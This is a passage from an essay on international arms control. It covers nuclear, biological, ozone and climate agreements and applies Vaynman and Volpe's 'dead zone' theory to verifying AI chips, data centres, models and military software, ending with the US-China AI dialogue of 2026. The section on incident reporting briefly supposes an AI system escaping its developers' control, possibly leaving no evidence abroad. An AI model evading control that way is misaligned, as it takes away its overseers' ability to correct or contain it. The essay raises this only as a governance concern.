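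Lohn's method also has serious problems. If two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, their combined belief is 32% when they treat the remaining 85% and 80% as unknown. If they treat the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe, it falls to 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that belief and plausibility, like probability, attempt to quantify the unknowable. His method is more helpful for finding out why experts disagree than for deciding who is right.

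*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the AI as Normal Technology website, argues more fundamentally that extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for its probability to be estimated from history, and that no theory exists from which to deduce it. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts such estimates with the probability that a bridge will collapse. Engineers have seen many bridges and understand their materials, so two careful engineers should reach similar figures. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list all the harmful events advanced AI might cause, so any total calculated from such a list will be incomplete. The paper suggests systematically inventing plausible disasters, then estimating the losses and likelihood of each.

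These objections are strongest against precise totals, such as the chance that AI will end civilisation by 2100. They are weaker against estimates for particular links, because researchers can count false alarms, measure how long hospitals take to recover from cyberattacks, or compare food prices before and after an export ban. Refusing to use any numbers is also a problem, because a government still has to decide how much to spend on each danger, and if it gives no figure for a risk, it may in practice budget as if the risk were zero.

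A government can often decide whether to fund a safeguard without knowing the total risk. Suppose a network of crisis hotlines cost $100 million a year, and a war it might prevent would do $10 trillion of damage. The network would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of that war by one in 100,000. Experts who disagree 250-fold about the overall danger might still agree that a working hotline does at least that much.

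## What has decided whether dangerous technologies could be controlled

Governments can agree on a hotline fairly easily because neither side has to give up weapons or let in inspectors. Limiting a dangerous technology usually requires one or both. Each government has to consider what it would lose by complying, whether it could catch a rival cheating, and how much the rival could gain before it was caught.

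Imperfect inspections can deter cheating, but they have to catch more of it when cheating is more valuable. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if inspectors catch it. On average, it gains from cheating unless the chance of detection is at least G / (G + L). If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 5, inspectors need to catch about two-thirds of cheating. If the gain rises to 100 and the penalty stays the same, they need to catch about 95%.

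### From the Baruch Plan to nuclear inspections

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mines to reactors, and could search any country for secret plants. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the system was working. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment.

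The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order: countries would destroy their bombs first and discuss inspections later. The United States would then have given up its monopoly for a promise it could not check.

Inspectors could probably have found mines and large plants, but they probably could not have found a few hidden bombs, which would have been extremely valuable if nobody else had any. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union, which abstained along with Poland, never accepted it. Stalin had made the bomb a priority in August 1945, so a plan with a fairer sequence of steps might have failed too.

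The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 placed lighter obligations on countries that already had nuclear weapons than on other members. The nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline, and to share civilian nuclear technology. The others gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

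IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A large plant can separate about 8,000 kilograms a year from used fuel, so a measurement error of 1% amounts to ten bombs' worth. Because measurements alone could miss that much, inspectors also use cameras and seals.

A country could still get a bomb by cheating. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA regularly visited. Most members have since accepted stronger rules that let inspectors visit more places. But detecting cheating helps only if other countries can act on it. In 1992 the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but North Korea built a bomb anyway.

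### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspections. The United States gave up little by joining, because it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks and President Nixon had ended its offensive biological programme in 1969. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. This gave the country weapons that its rivals had renounced, at little risk of punishment. Western governments became suspicious after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted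 the violation in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection system in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss determined cheats and expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

The convention still has some value, because no government can openly defend having such weapons. It also already covers weapons designed with AI, because it bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues more generally that trying to remove every ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies.

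### Ozone and carbon dioxide

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could sell substitutes. American officials calculated that cuts would be worth the cost even if the United States acted alone, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. Rich countries paid for poorer ones to switch and gave them more time. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

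A factory that cheated could save money, but its government gained no military advantage. Scientists could also detect large violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell again. Countries have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals that the protocol bans.

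Climate agreements require much larger sacrifices, because fossil fuels still provide about 80% of the world's energy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left that agreement for the second time in January 2026.

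Inspection is a smaller problem for climate agreements, because fuel sales reveal most of a country's carbon dioxide emissions. The larger problem is that each country pays for its own cuts while the benefits go to everyone. If a country that suffers 2% of the world's climate damage spends $100 to prevent $300 of damage worldwide, it gets back only $6. It can avoid that expense without cheating by choosing a weak target. Cheap solar panels and batteries now make some cuts worthwhile for the country that pays for them, as the CFC substitutes did.

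### Why some inspections are useless or too revealing

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why governments can inspect some weapons and not others. Nearly all military technology has a civilian counterpart, so calling a technology dual-use does little to explain the difference. They think two other characteristics matter more.

The first is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a military drone can look just like a civilian one. The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

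The second factor is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more uses it has, the more a government risks by letting inspectors in. Nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But because drones have many uses, someone checking a factory for armed drones might also discover weaknesses in unarmed military drones, or a company's trade secrets.

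| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to a treaty (long-range missiles after 1970) | Inspections could reveal too much, but governments can often manage without them (warships) |
| Hard to tell apart | Governments need close inspections and can usually tolerate them (nuclear fuel) | Governments need close inspections but cannot tolerate them (cyber weapons, drones) |

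Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the bottom right a "dead zone". A light inspection there is useless because it can't distinguish a weapon from a civilian product, and a thorough one reveals too much.

They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, some of which changed enough over time to count more than once, making 29 cases. Five cases were in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only arms control agreement they found for any of these is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no way of checking compliance.

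The best evidence comes from technologies that changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing the number of their ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles were mostly in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still used open launch pads. The two countries then limited their missiles without on-site inspections. Better spy satellites also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence assessment that relied on the visible differences between missiles and space rockets.

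Military and civilian satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. Early ones were easy to distinguish, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without setting up inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian.

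The theory explains obstacles to agreement better than it explains outcomes. Nuclear technology had few uses in 1946 too, but the Baruch Plan failed. The researchers also had to judge how to classify each technology, and five cases are too few to show that agreement in the dead zone is impossible.

Governments can sometimes limit what inspectors learn. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period. Better sensors are a less reliable solution. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can help check compliance, but that a rival could use the same information for military advantage.

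### Applying the theory to AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. Their test excluded components such as microprocessors and supporting technologies such as electricity, so this conclusion goes beyond the cases they studied. They also treat AI as one technology, although chips, data centres, models and military software present different problems.

An inspector cannot tell from a chip whether it will train a chatbot or a targeting program, but an agreement limiting the total number of advanced chips would only require counting them. IAEA inspectors similarly track a country's uranium and plutonium without having to guess its intentions. The count would have to be accurate, because if inspectors missed 2% of a country's million advanced chips, those 20,000 could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, in about a month. Such a limit would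 also restrict civilian AI, which makes it far more expensive than a limit on plutonium.

The largest data centres are easy to find because they are huge and use as much electricity as a city. Satellite images can help estimate how much computing they do, but can't show what it is for. An inspector with access to the computers might see companies' private data or military work. Researchers have proposed sealed devices that would record how much computing the chips had done without revealing the data. Rival governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the devices, and none has yet agreed to try them.

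A trained model is a file, so inspectors could never confirm that a government had deleted every copy. Shared tests of what a model can do are more acceptable than handing over its weights because they reveal less, but inspectors would need to know that they were testing the model in use.

Military software is the hardest to inspect. A government trying to prove that a drone attacks only with a person's approval might have to show code that also reveals how the drone finds its targets. The government could install different code the next day.

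Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest regulating what governments do with AI instead of what they own. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union took this approach to warships. It set rules for how the two navies' ships behaved near each other but did not limit how many ships either side had, and each navy could see whether the other complied. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) notes that even enemies in total war have sometimes refrained from using certain weapons or tactics.

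A similar rule for AI might forbid cyberattacks on nuclear command and control. The main drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that governments could respond only after a violation had done its damage, which may be tolerable for a collision at sea but much less so for an attack on a missile-warning system.

AI companies would also have to cooperate. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design rules. A government can still act quickly against its own companies. According to Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, the United States used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from the company's most powerful models. But the order did not commit the United States to any restraint,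 so it gave rivals no reason to restrain themselves.

### Why governments wait

Most arms control covers weapons that at least one side already has. This is partly because governments can't foresee every dangerous invention, and Canfil thinks secrecy explains the rest (*Controlling Tomorrow*, 2019, revised May 2026).

Countries developing a new technology hide their work so that rivals can't copy it. The leading country therefore doesn't know how close its rivals are, and an early limit looks like giving up an advantage for nothing. By the time it learns that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually in use or close to it, and the leader is stuck in a competition it can't win. Only a government that suspects its lead will be short has a good reason to propose limits early.

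Canfil supports this with a mathematical model, data on early agreements since 1850, and case studies of weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. Treaties in the 1970s banned hostile weather modification and nuclear weapons on the seabed. Governments gave up little by accepting these bans, because neither kind of weapon looked very useful, so these cases may be weak evidence about a technology that governments badly want.

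The argument fits the American monopoly on the atomic bomb fairly well. Some scientists expected a Soviet bomb within about five years, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take twenty. Officials who believed Groves had less reason to compromise in 1946. Similarly, a government that expects its lead in AI to last a few months should want limits more than one that expects its lead to become decisive.

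Governments also delay because they want to stay flexible while they are still adopting a technology, a motive Perry World House discusses, citing Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*. Another reason, according to the British International Studies Association (BISA), is that the countries that invent a technology often want different rules from everyone else.

A crisis can overcome such reluctance. Five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, countries agreed on a treaty requiring governments to warn each other of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global AI rules may also become politically possible only after a crisis. But relying on a crisis works only if people survive the first one and understand it well enough to learn from it.

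### Five technologies compared

The table compares the technologies discussed so far. The entries for molecular manufacturing are guesses, because it does not exist.

| | Nuclear weapons | Fossil fuels | Biotechnology | Molecular manufacturing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None worldwide, though many countries lack oil | Skill more than materials | Unknown, perhaps energy | Advanced chips for training, but little for copying |
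| Visibility | High for tests and large plants, low for warheads | High | Low | Probably low | High for large data centres, low for models |
| Capable actors | Nine states, with others able to build a bomb | Almost everyone | Many laboratories, but few able to make a weapon | None today | A few leading developers and many users |
| Speed of harm | Minutes, then years of possible famine | Decades | Days to months | Possibly days or weeks | Seconds for some cyberattacks, decades for social change |
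| Reversibility | States can dismantle weapons but not undo their use | Very low, since carbon dioxide lasts for centuries | Low once a disease spreads | Perhaps very low if machines copy themselves | High for an online service, very low for published weights |
| Civilian value | Moderate for nuclear power, almost none for bombs | Very high | Very high | Potentially enormous | High and growing |

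A scarce input and limited civilian value seem to matter more than visibility or speed of harm in deciding whether a technology can be controlled. Fossil fuels are harder to give up than the bomb because a country without a replacement would lose most of its energy, not just a weapon. Visibility alone does not make a technology controllable, or climate agreements would have worked better than the NPT. Nuclear weapons can do their damage within minutes, yet governments have controlled them more successfully than fossil fuels, whose harm takes decades.

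Like nuclear weapons, AI depends on a scarce input, in this case chips. Like fossil fuels, it has great civilian value, and like biological agents, trained models are easy to copy. Control is therefore most practical before or during training, when a developer still needs many chips at one site or a few connected sites. It becomes harder after someone releases the weights, and may also become harder as better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips.

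Dumbacher compares technologies by whether they do physical damage directly. Binding agreements cover aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons, whereas cyber operations have only informal rules and automation has none. She expects artificial general intelligence to follow the pattern of cyber operations and automation.

Two of her own examples complicate this division. Autonomous weapons can do physical damage, but the only agreement she lists for them is a political declaration. The radio spectrum is intangible, but countries have binding rules for it through the International Telecommunication Union. Radio users have a strong reason to comply, because someone who broadcasts on another country's frequency may ruin both signals. Control probably depends more on whether breaking the rules also hurts the violator than on whether the technology is physical.

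### Treaties and AI agreements in late 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. It expired on 5 February 2026. In *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, Rakotoarimanga (2026) describes it as the last binding set of transparency rules for the two countries' strategic nuclear forces. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the expiry mainly removed legal limits. Perry World House blames the failure to extend the treaty mainly on the war in Ukraine and on American concern about China's build-up.

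The NPT remains in force, but its members cannot agree on how to strengthen it. Their review conference, normally held every five years, ended in May 2026 without an agreed document for the third time in a row, even after the chair had cut the draft down to basic principles. In 2025 Iran, an NPT member, suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities. Attacks meant to stop a country from getting a bomb can therefore leave inspectors knowing less about its programme.

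AI has attracted more diplomacy than nuclear weapons have, but no binding limits apply to it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. Outside auditors could still be useful if they can report what they find, because companies know far more about their models than governments do.

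An executive order issued the same day uses "super intelligence" to mean all artificial intelligence, not only systems far more capable than people (Bello 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*). Bello objects that a term this broad cannot mark the point at which governments should check a system more closely. Any agreement that limits the most dangerous systems would need a narrower definition.

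Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around a regional summit on 18–19 November. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

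Sharing test methods avoids the worst problems of the dead zone, because neither country has to show the other its models. But the channel for reporting incidents depends on governments being honest. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until Sweden detected the radiation two days after the accident. An AI system that escaped its developers' control might leave no evidence abroad, and a government could be tempted to hide the failure from its main rival. The channel is more likely to work if the incident also threatens the government that has to report it.

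### Using AI talks to reduce nuclear risk

Perry World House launched a project in November 2026 to restart cooperation on nuclear weapons by drawing on interest in AI. It thinks agreements on AI in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than agreements on AI or nuclear weapons alone, and it wants proposals that China could accept. Governments readily reject the idea of an AI that launches weapons by itself, but Perry World House notes that they have not formally committed to renouncing it.

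Supporters of the proposal also answer the common objection that AI changes too fast for treaties. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would cover systems that will still be developing for years. It expects private companies to complicate a treaty but also to help, because some of their testing standards are already public and a treaty could refer to them without exposing secret military programmes. The argument about slow adoption fits how militaries took up electricity and radio, but it is less reassuring for software they can install without buying new equipment.

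Recent history gives the proposal some support. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later, Presidents Biden and Xi made their joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The two countries could agree on AI while the nuclear talks were suspended, partly because the agreement did not require either of them to give up any missiles.

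The main danger of linking issues is that they can fail together. In August 2022, after a senior American politician visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military meetings with the United States and suspended climate talks. At Reykjavik in 1986, President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing on huge nuclear cuts, but the deal collapsed because Gorbachev insisted on limits to Reagan's missile-defence programme. The following February, Gorbachev separated intermediate-range missiles from that dispute, and in December the two countries signed a treaty banning the land-based ones.

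If separate talks on AI and nuclear weapons each had an independent 40% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded but only a 16% chance that both did. Combining them into a single package with a 50% chance of success would raise the chance of getting both agreements from 16% to 50%, but it would also raise the chance of getting neither from 36% to 50%. Linking the talks makes sense if each country can trade something it cares less about for something it cares more about, but it makes less sense if an unrelated quarrel, such as one over Taiwan, is likely to stop the whole package.

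The safer version of the Perry World House proposal would cover both subjects in the same meetings but in separate agreements. The United States and China could turn their statement on human control into a formal commitment, then discuss warning each other about AI failures that affect nuclear forces. Neither step would require inspectors or a prior deal on warhead numbers. But neither would replace New START, because a country can keep people in charge of every launch decision without limiting how many warheads it builds.
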